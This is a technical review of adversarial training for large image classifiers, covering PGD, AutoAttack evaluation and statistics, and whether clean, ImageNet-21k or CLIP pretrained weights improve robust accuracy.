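# Pretrained weights and web-scale data in adversarial training of large vision models

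## Adversarial training and the places where pretraining can enter it

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Even if an ordinary classifier is right about most photographs, someone can make it wrong about nearly all of them by altering them so slightly that a person would not notice. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples built against it as it trains. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count it among the few defences that stronger attacks had not broken. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, which for years limited it to small networks and small pictures while ordinary vision models grew and were trained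 on hundreds of millions of web images. Recent work tries to close that gap by either starting adversarial training from ordinary pretrained weights or running it on web-scale data.

### A small change to one picture

A colour photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The threat model defines how an attacker may change those numbers. Under the most common one, the ℓ∞ threat model, the attacker may change every number by up to a radius ε. The radius is written as a fraction, such as ε = 4/255, because programs rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1. With this radius, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 64 and 200 can end up with red between 116 and 124, green between 60 and 68, and blue between 196 and 204. The attacker also knows everything about the network, including its weights.

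*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of a digital clock that an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) classified as a space heater after its colour values were changed by at most 16 on a scale of 256, about four times the radius above. The effect was much larger inside the network than in the picture. Units that had responded mainly to the meaningful parts of the clean image now responded all over the frame.

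This definition of attack is narrow. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A network trained against one threat model can still fail under another.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside the first:

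$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big)$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label, both drawn from the training distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. θ is the full set of network weights. δ is the perturbation, with one number for each colour value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among those numbers, so the condition under "max" is the radius rule. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The inner part is a search for the worst allowed version of each image, and the outer part is a search for weights that do well even on those versions.

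If the loss stayed small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack could succeed. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate search. To test how much this search might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so the researchers conjectured that other methods using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss. Their experiments used small images and do not prove the conjecture.

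### One training step

Their search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For one image it goes like this. The program first draws a random δ inside the allowed range. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction. If any entry of δ now exceeds the radius, the program cuts it back to the limit, and this cutting back is the projection. In one line:

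$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

Suppose one colour value is 120, the radius is 4 and the step is 2. A random start might put it at 121.5. If the loss rises with that value, the next step takes it to 123.5. Another step in the same direction would reach 125.5, so the projection brings it back to 124. All 150,528 values are updated this way at once. Using the sign of the gradient is natural under this threat model because each value can change by up to 4 regardless of the others, so there is no reason to move a value less when its gradient is small.

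After K such steps (the attack then goes by the name PGD-K) the program treats x + δ as a normal training image and updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where η is the learning rate. For the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Differentiating at the perturbed image is legitimate if δ really is the worst case and the loss is smooth, by a classical result called Danskin's theorem. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss went down steadily in training anyway.

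The version that needs the least compute, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size ε from the clean image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, illustrate it with a panda that is classified as a "gibbon" after one step. A network trained on such attacks can learn to withstand them but have no resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure that is easy to miss. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting and found that a random start largely avoids it, provided the step is not too large. The problem persists, and *SORA* (2026), on fast adversarial training, keeps plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome it.

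### Why the cost grows with the attack

Each attack step needs the gradient with respect to the image, which takes a forward and backward pass through the whole network. The weight update takes one more such pass, so training on an image with K attack steps takes about K + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. PGD-2 takes three and PGD-7 takes eight. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this count and reports that a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7. That is a little under seven times as long, roughly in line with the eightfold increase expected from the count.

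CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, each 32 × 32 pixels, or about a forty-ninth of the area of a 224-pixel image. A factor of seven is manageable there, but on ImageNet it was too much for most groups. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training at that scale, which ran on 53 parallel workers. Xie and colleagues then trained a ResNet-101 with 30 attack steps on 128 V100 GPUs in about 38 hours. That run went through 1.28 million images 110 times, which by the K + 1 count is about 4.4 billion forward-backward passes, compared with 141 million for the same schedule without attacks.

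Robustness seems to need bigger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify the images with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore takes the most compute on the networks where it is most likely to work.

Shafahi and colleagues reduce the computation by using one backward pass to update both the image and the weights, and they repeat each batch several times to build up a stronger attack. The one-step method of Wong and colleagues takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the data. These methods made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation, but the field did not move to large models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) still described the field as centred on CIFAR-10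 and networks the size of ResNet-50, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still called ImageNet-sized data challenging.

### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is infeasible for large networks, so evaluators run an attack and count an image as robust if the attack fails. A better attack might have succeeded, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the attack and the perturbation radius are reported with them.

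PGD can be too weak for this purpose. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice stalls the search. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also causes trouble when the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, because the gradient then rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they divided its scores by a constant, PGD, which had been nearly useless, began to find adversarial examples.

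Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the gap between the correct class and a rival by a gap between other scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
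- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only from the network's outputs, with 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with this set of attacks, and for 13 of them the robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the original claim. They proposed the set as a minimum test for new defences.

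The usual ImageNet version comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues fixed a random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images for everyone to use and set the radius at 4/255. Models may use their own input resolution, most often 224 pixels. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls this radius the most common setup for ImageNet but evaluates with PGD-40 on the whole validation set, so papers that use the same radius may run different tests. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, sometimes use a shorter attack to save time and say its results are within one to two points of full AutoAttack.

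### The sampling error of a percentage

If a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on a sample of n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This error is largest at p = 50%, and robust accuracies on ImageNet are often near 50%.

| Test images | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval | 95% interval for the gap between two models on separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
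| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | ±0.4 points | ±0.6 points |

The intervals in the last column are too wide when both models are tested on the same images, as on RobustBench, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The width then depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens on 10% of the images and the gap is small, the 95% interval for the gap shrinks to about ±0.9 points with 5,000 images and ±2.0 with 1,000. Papers rarely publish this rate, so readers usually have to guess it. On 5,000 shared images, a gap of half a point is weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of three points is probably real.

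Randomness in the attack has very little effect on the result. Over four random seeds, the AutoAttack result for an ImageNet ResNet-18 varied by about 0.01 points. Results also vary when the same recipe is trained again, which the table does not show. Shafahi and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 recipe five times and reported a spread of ±0.19 points in robust accuracy, but nobody repeats very large runs that many times.

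### Vision transformers, ImageNet and CLIP

Most of the large models are vision transformers, or ViTs. A ViT, as described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It then uses attention to update each token with information from all the others. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so 16-pixel patches give 196 tokens for a 224-pixel image and 49 for a 112-pixel image. Fewer tokens mean less computation in every pass, including the attack's passes. The original sizes were Base (B, 86 million weights), Large (L, 307 million) and Huge (H, 632 million). Later work added a smaller S and a larger g. "ViT-L/16" means the Large size with 16-pixel patches.

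A ViT has fewer built-in assumptions about image structure than a convolutional network, so it has to learn more from data. In ordinary training, larger ViTs showed their full advantage only with about 300 million images, far more than ImageNet-1k contains.

Most of these tests use ImageNet-1k, a labelled set with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, whose size depends on the release. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) counts 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. A copy of the winter 2021 release on Hugging Face has about 13.15 million images in 19,167 classes. ImageNet-21k's classes overlap, so one photograph of a chair may be labelled "chair" and another "furniture".

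*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder originally trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web, without adversarial attacks. Each encoder turns its input into a vector. For a batch of N image-caption pairs, training pulls the vectors of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairings apart. CLIP can then classify an image without a fixed list of classes by encoding the class names as text and picking the name whose vector is closest to the image's. One can also keep only the image encoder and add an ordinary classification layer.

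### Three questions about pretraining

In the objective above, pretraining can change the starting weights θ, the training data D, or how much computation goes into the inner maximum early in adversarial training.

Clean pretraining means training a network without attacks and then using its weights as the starting point for adversarial training. Singh and colleagues argue that this helps because adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimisation problem in which runs can fail outright, and a network that already has a low loss on clean images gets through the early stages more easily. One reason to doubt this is that an ordinary classifier has almost no robustness to transfer. Mądry and colleagues also argue that a robust network needs a more complicated boundary between classes, so adversarial training may have to undo part of what the network learned in pretraining. Even if clean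 weights do help, weights from a larger source such as ImageNet-21k or CLIP would not necessarily help more.

Whether more data helps during adversarial training itself, where the extra images are attacked too, is a separate question from whether it helps to start from ImageNet-21k weights. With pretrained weights, the adversarial stage may use only ImageNet-1k images. It also matters whether "more data" means more distinct images or more samples seen, which counts repeats. Three hundred passes through ImageNet-1k come to 384 million samples seen, as many as one pass through 384 million different web images.

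Adversarial pretraining uses attacked images from the start, but saves compute by using few attack steps and often few tokens. A short stage of adversarial fine-tuning follows, with stronger attacks on full-sized images. AdvXL, the framework of Wang and colleagues, works this way. A web-scale run tends to combine more data, a larger network and a low-compute first stage, so its final robust accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of them. Separating their effects requires pairs of runs that differ in one respect and match in either samples seen or total training compute, including the compute spent on attacks.

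## Starting adversarial training from an ordinary ImageNet classifier

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) reports 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, each with about 77% clean accuracy. Yet adversarial training often reaches higher robust accuracy when it starts from the weights of an ordinary classifier than when it starts from random weights.

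Part of the reason, as Singh and colleagues argue, is the low clean loss of such weights. The inner search may always choose δ = 0, so for any weights θ

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\, L(\theta, x, y)$$

A network cannot have a low adversarial loss without a low clean loss, but with pretrained weights the adversarial loss may still start very high. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 under any attack, and an ordinary classifier that is confidently wrong can have a higher loss. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) observed in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that ordinary fine-tuning on a car-recognition task lowered the clean loss and raised the adversarial loss. Pretrained weights presumably help because their features already separate the classes,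 and adversarial training can rework those features.

### How training from random weights stalls

A linear classifier shows what can go wrong without such features. Take two classes with labels y = ±1 and a weight vector w. The worst perturbation within radius ε lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1 + \exp(-y\,w^{\top}x + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big)$$

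At w = 0 the classifier ignores its input. Moving away from zero lowers the loss only if the gain from the data, which depends on the average of yx, exceeds the penalty ε‖w‖₁. If ε is at least as large as the largest entry of that average, w = 0 is the best solution, and training returns a constant classifier. If ε is slightly smaller, the loss falls only slowly as w moves away from zero.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved a multi-class version of this result and looked for the same behaviour in deep networks, whose random starting weights are usually close to zero. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger radius gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed nearer their starting point. Some runs ended as constant classifiers. For a ResNet-18 at 8/255, raising the radius gradually from zero increased accuracy under a 100-step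 attack from 42.7% to 44.3%.

Adversarial training can also fail on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a ViT-S with a training recipe designed for ImageNet alone, using one-step attacks and strong data augmentation (random distortion, blending and cutting of the training images). It reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%, apparently because the training images had been too hard for a network that could not yet recognise anything.

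### Early results on CIFAR-10

The first studies of pretraining for robustness used small images and differed in the kind of pretraining they tested. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially pretrained a wide residual network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, robust accuracy still reached 46.6%, so much of the robustness came from pretraining. They report that pretraining without an adversary gave no substantial robustness. Five epochs at a low learning rate may have been too few to rebuild non-robust features.

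Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared clean and adversarial pretraining. Their pretraining tasks needed no labels (one was to predict how far an image had been rotated) and used only the CIFAR-10 training images. A ResNet-50 starting from random weights reached 47.2% accuracy under PGD-20. It reached 50.4% to 51.0% after clean pretraining, depending on which of three tasks was used, and 49.6% to 51.1% after adversarial pretraining. Clean weights were as good a starting point as robust ones here, provided the whole network then went through adversarial training. Both kinds of pretraining also cut the fine-tuning needed from 99 epochs to between 45 and 60, not counting the pretraining.

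The gap was much wider with vision transformers. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) pretrained models on clean ImageNet images, then adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with PGD-10 at 8/255. A ViT-B trained from random weights underfit, resisting attacks on only about 30% of its own training images. Starting from ImageNet weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Without gradient clipping, pretrained ViT-B runs still collapsed to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

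The gain Mo and colleagues report combines the effects of pretrained weights and additional data, because ImageNet supplies over a million images that CIFAR-10 lacks. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, pretraining and adversarial training have to use the same images.

### The ImageNet-1k ablation

Singh and colleagues took ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, trained them adversarially on ImageNet-1k, and compared them with the same models trained adversarially from random weights. Every run lasted 50 epochs and used two steps of Auto-PGD at radius 4/255, with random cropping as the only augmentation. They tested the models with AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images.

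The networks were a ConvNeXt-T (a modernised convolutional network with 28.6 million weights), an isotropic ConvNeXt-S (convolutional blocks arranged like those of a ViT) and a ViT-S. Each also had a version with a convolutional stem, which replaces the step that cuts the image into patches with a few small convolutional layers.

| Network | Clean accuracy, random → pretrained | Robust accuracy, random → pretrained | Gain in robust accuracy |
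|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 → 69.4 | 37.1 → 41.6 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 → 69.1 | 37.6 → 42.2 | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 → 68.0 | 31.7 → 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 → 69.5 | 33.5 → 41.8 | 8.3 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 → 66.8 | 31.8 → 39.1 | 7.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 → 71.2 | 34.4 → 44.3 | 9.9 |

All six gains are well above the sampling error of a 5,000-image test, and clean accuracy also rose. The ViT-like designs gained most. Such networks are harder to train, so this fits the idea that pretraining helps with optimisation. Robustness to other kinds of attack did not always improve. Under an ℓ2 attack, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value, the plain ConvNeXt-T rose from 28.9% to 42.4%, but the plain ViT-S fell from 35.5% to 34.5%.

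No public weights existed for the networks with a new stem, so Singh and colleagues gave the stem random weights, copied the remaining layers from the standard pretrained model, and trained the whole network on clean images for 100 epochs. That brought clean accuracy to within about a point of the original. The clean training seems to have mattered little. In a separate test with heavy augmentation, they began adversarial training with the stem still random. The ViT-S reached 43.3% and the ConvNeXt-T 46.2%, compared with 44.0% and 47.5% when clean training came first.

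Starting from pretrained weights also allowed a ConvNeXt to train normally with heavy augmentation, which had made training fail from random weights. The ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy rose by a further 4.9 points to 46.5%. For the ViT-S, heavy augmentation made almost no difference at 50 epochs (39.2% robust accuracy).

### A faster start or a higher final level

The 50 epochs in the table cover only the adversarial stage, which takes 150 forward-backward passes per training image with two attack steps. The plain ViT-S started from DeiT-S weights, and Bai and colleagues give 300 epochs as the default length of that recipe, which adds about 300 passes. On that count, the pretrained run used three times as much computation as the random-start run, and a fair control would have trained from random weights for about 150 adversarial epochs. Singh and colleagues did not train such a control, so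 the table does not show whether the random-start networks would have caught up with longer training. The practical advice still holds, because people who download the clean weights do not have to repeat the pretraining.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 study by He and colleagues, which found that in ordinary training for object detection, randomly initialized networks matched pretrained ones after training for long enough. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit from training for 80 epochs instead of 40, but they started from pretrained weights by default, so their result is weak evidence about whether longer training helps networks that start from random weights.

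Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) came closest to running a control in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, where they trained some of the same networks without starting from an ordinary classifier. Their ConvNeXt-T also collapsed under heavy augmentation, to 0.08% accuracy, below the 0.1% expected from guessing. It trained well after they limited augmentation to crops, flips and colour changes, raised the perturbation radius gradually over ten epochs, and increased the weight decay (which steadily pulls all weights towards zero) tenfold to 0.5.

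| ConvNeXt-T run at 4/255 | Start | Augmentation | Adversarial-stage passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | random | crops only | 150 | 37.1% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | random | light | 220 | 44.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | pretrained | crops only | 150 | 41.6% |
| Singh and colleagues | pretrained | heavy | 150 | 46.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | pretrained | heavy | 900 | 48.6% |

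A random start with a better recipe and somewhat longer training thus beat the pretrained start in its basic form by almost three points. For the plain ViT-S, the random start reached 31.8% in Singh and colleagues' experiment and 37.9% in Debenedetti and colleagues', which cuts the pretrained network's lead from 7.3 points to 1.2. A good part of the gap in the ablation therefore comes from a short schedule and settings that did not suit random weights.

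The best training settings seem to depend on the starting weights. The large weight decay added 3.0 points for Debenedetti and colleagues on XCiT-S, another transformer. When Singh and colleagues tried the same value on a pretrained ConvNeXt-T with the new stem, robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. Strong decay may erase what the model learned in pretraining, although the two recipes also differ in other ways. Using the same recipe to compare both starting points could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

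The remaining advantage looks small for a larger model with long training. Singh and colleagues cite the ViT-B from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, which trained with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs without starting from clean weights and reached 53.5%. Their own ViT-B, with clean weights, a convolutional stem and 250 epochs, reached 54.7%. The stem alone could explain the 1.2-point difference. There is good evidence that clean weights make the start of training faster and more reliable, but only weak evidence that they improve final robustness.

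### When the new task differs from the old one

In the ImageNet ablation, the pretrained network had already been trained to recognize the 1,000 classes. Ngnawé and colleagues studied the case where it had not. They took six ordinary pretrained networks, replaced the final layer with a random one, and trained them adversarially for 50 epochs on five small datasets, including aircraft models, car models and everyday objects. With the radius fixed at 4/255, in many runs the network barely learned the task. A Swin-B transformer reached 7.7% clean and 4.8% robust accuracy on the aircraft, compared with 80.0% and 57.2% on the everyday objects of Caltech256.

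Ordinary fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch. When training used attacks at 4/255, accuracy did not pass 5% until around epoch 10 for the everyday objects, around epoch 25 for the cars and after epoch 30 for the aircraft. Final results were worse on the datasets that took longer to pass 5%.

The remedy is to increase the attack radius gradually. The radius is zero for the first 12 epochs, so the network learns the new classes without attacks. It then rises linearly until epoch 37 and stays at full strength. With this schedule, Swin-B reached 73.8% clean accuracy on the aircraft dataset and 32.0% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. This agrees with the argument about clean loss, since ImageNet weights alone do not give a low clean loss on aircraft images, but the first 12 epochs of training do.

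Ngnawé and colleagues found that jumping straight from zero to the full radius was unstable, and accuracy often dropped to its initial level and stayed there. But Singh and colleagues made the same jump on ImageNet without trouble. This may be because ImageNet has far more images, so its adversarial stage has more updates in which to recover. Ngnawé and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Networks with adversarially pretrained weights mostly avoided the problem. With a fixed radius, an adversarially pretrained Swin reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset. Its robust accuracy was 24.5 points higher than that of the ordinary Swin trained with the radius schedule. For adversarially pretrained networks, the schedule raised clean accuracy but often lowered robust accuracy, which fell to 49.9% for the Swin on the aircraft dataset.

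### Robust weights as a start for a larger radius

Weights that are robust at one radius can also be a starting point for training at a larger one. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that adversarial training from random weights at very large radii could not reduce the loss even on the training images. Starting from ordinary pretrained weights did not help. But a CIFAR-10 network already robust at 8/255 reached 32% robust accuracy at 16/255 after five more epochs at that radius, compared with 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. The method worked less well at 32/255, where the network kept only 33% clean and 16% robust accuracy.

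Singh and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet by taking networks trained at 4/255 and training them for 25 more epochs at 8/255 with a low learning rate. They compared these with XCiT networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs.

| Network | Route to 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | from scratch | 63.5% | 25.0% |
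| ViT-S, convolutional stem | from 4/255 | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| XCiT-L | from scratch | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | from 4/255 | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | from 4/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

The networks and recipes differ, so ConvNeXt-B's 4.5-point lead over XCiT-L does not measure the effect of the warm start. The same ConvNeXt-B already led by 6.8 points at 4/255 (54.4% to 47.6%), so its lead shrank at the larger radius. Most of the robustness at 8/255 also seems to come from the earlier training. A ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues had trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 only, with no fine-tuning, scored 30.4% at 8/255, which is above XCiT-L. The 25 epochs of fine-tuning then raised robust accuracy by roughly three points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Fine-tuning takes little extra compute for anyone who already has the 4/255 network,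 but there is no run of the same ConvNeXt-B trained at 8/255 from the beginning, so it is unclear whether starting at 4/255 also gives a better result.

Robust ImageNet weights also transfer to other datasets. Singh and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned their 8/255 networks for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs at ImageNet resolution. On Flowers-102, ConvNeXt-T with the stem reached 50.9% robust accuracy and XCiT-S 47.9%, a somewhat smaller gap than on ImageNet. Their robust accuracy was nearly equal on CIFAR-10 (56.0% for ConvNeXt-T and 56.1% for XCiT-S) and CIFAR-100 (32.3% and 32.2%), although ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was higher by 2.7 and 5.0 points. The researchers had to reduce the downsampling in the early layers to fit the small CIFAR images, so the networks no longer worked at the scale where they had learned to be robust.

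## Whether ImageNet-21k, masked-image or CLIP weights are a better start

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the clean accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers from 75.8% to 84.6% for a ViT-B and from 83.8% to 85.8% for a ConvNeXt-B. If adversarial training benefits from starting with low clean loss, ImageNet-21k weights should be a better start than ImageNet-1k weights. Liu and colleagues also expected the extra data to help by reducing overfitting. Adversarially trained networks overfit easily, meaning that they resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones.

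But the overfitting argument is incomplete, because starting from ImageNet-21k weights adds no images to the adversarial stage, which still uses only ImageNet-1k. The extra data can help only through what the network learned from it and still retains after a long stage of adversarial training on the smaller set.

### ImageNet-21k against ImageNet-1k weights

Singh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They replaced their usual ImageNet-1k weights with weights trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and ran the same adversarial training with heavy augmentation.

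| Network | Adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy, 1k → 21k weights | Robust accuracy, 1k → 21k weights | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 71.0 → 71.6 | 46.5 → 46.7 | +0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 72.4 → 72.2 | 48.6 → 48.3 | −0.3 |
| ViT-B | 50 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 50.0 → 49.6 | −0.4 |

On the 5,000 test images, these changes come to about 10, 15 and 20 images. Even a gap of 20 images would exceed sampling error only if the two networks had different outcomes on fewer than about 2% of the test set, which is unlikely for separately trained networks, so the signs of the changes are uninformative. The results are still evidence against a large benefit. If the networks' outcomes differ on 10% of the images, the 95% interval for each change is about ±0.9 points, which makes a gain above one point unlikely in all three comparisons.

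The ViT-B result is the most surprising of the three because ordinary ViTs gain so much from ImageNet-21k. Singh and colleagues note that Mo and colleagues also saw no advantage for ImageNet-21k over ImageNet-1k weights when training robust CIFAR-10 models.

### Swin-B and ViT-B in ARES-Bench

In their benchmark, ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared pretrained weights from ImageNet-21k, SimMIM and CLIP's image encoder against a baseline of random weights. SimMIM is a form of masked-image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in the many hidden patches of a picture without using labels. They trained every network on ImageNet-1k with three-step PGD at 4/255 and the same augmentation.

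| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | random | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | random | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

These accuracies come from 1,000 validation images, so each image counts for 0.1 points. The ImageNet-21k start is one image ahead of random weights under AutoAttack and ten images behind under PGD-100. SimMIM's 1.4-point deficit would exceed sampling error only if the two networks had different outcomes on fewer than about 5% of the images, and two separately trained networks probably differ on more than that. CLIP's 6.9-point deficit is too large for sampling error to explain, since it exceeds the ±4.4-point margin of error that would apply even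 if the two networks had been tested on separate samples of this size. A single training run could still have gone badly for some other reason.

The Swin-B result is weaker evidence than Singh and colleagues' results that ImageNet-21k doesn't help, because a test on 1,000 images could easily miss a true gain of two points.

### Faster convergence or a higher final level

The two studies seem to disagree about pretraining in general. In the ImageNet ablation, clean weights beat random weights by several points, but in ARES-Bench they made no measurable difference for Swin-B. The length of training can explain this. Let R(t) be the robust accuracy of a network after t epochs of adversarial training from random weights. Suppose that pretrained weights are worth a head start of s epochs and nothing else. Then

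$$R_{\text{pre}}(t) \approx R(t+s), \qquad \text{gap}(t) \approx R(t+s) - R(t)$$

The gap between pretrained and random-start networks is wide while accuracy is rising quickly, and it shrinks towards zero as accuracy levels off. If pretrained weights also led to a better final network, the gap would settle at a positive value. Singh and colleagues measured gaps of 4.5 to 9.9 points after 50 epochs, when random-start networks were probably still improving. Liu and colleagues trained their random-start Swin-B for 300 epochs and found a gap of 0.1 points.

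The training curves in ARES-Bench also suggest that pretrained weights shorten adversarial training. By about epoch 100, the Swin-B with ImageNet-21k weights was competitive in robust accuracy with the network trained from random weights. With three attack steps, 100 epochs take 400 forward-backward passes per image and 300 epochs take 1,200. The difference of 800 passes through ImageNet-1k equals the computation of about 72 ordinary epochs on the 14.2 million images of ImageNet-21k at the same resolution. A group that downloads the weights therefore saves two thirds of the adversarial stage, but a group that does its own pretraining saves computation only if it pretrains for fewer than about 72 epochs.

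This probably overstates the speed-up. The learning rate in these runs falls gradually over the whole schedule, and networks usually gain accuracy as it falls. A random-start network on a 100-epoch schedule would likely do better at epoch 100 than one a third of the way through a 300-epoch schedule. Liu and colleagues also did not test an ImageNet-1k start. In the 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues, ImageNet-21k weights did no better than ImageNet-1k weights, so the head start may come from starting with any good ImageNet classifier rather than from the extra data.

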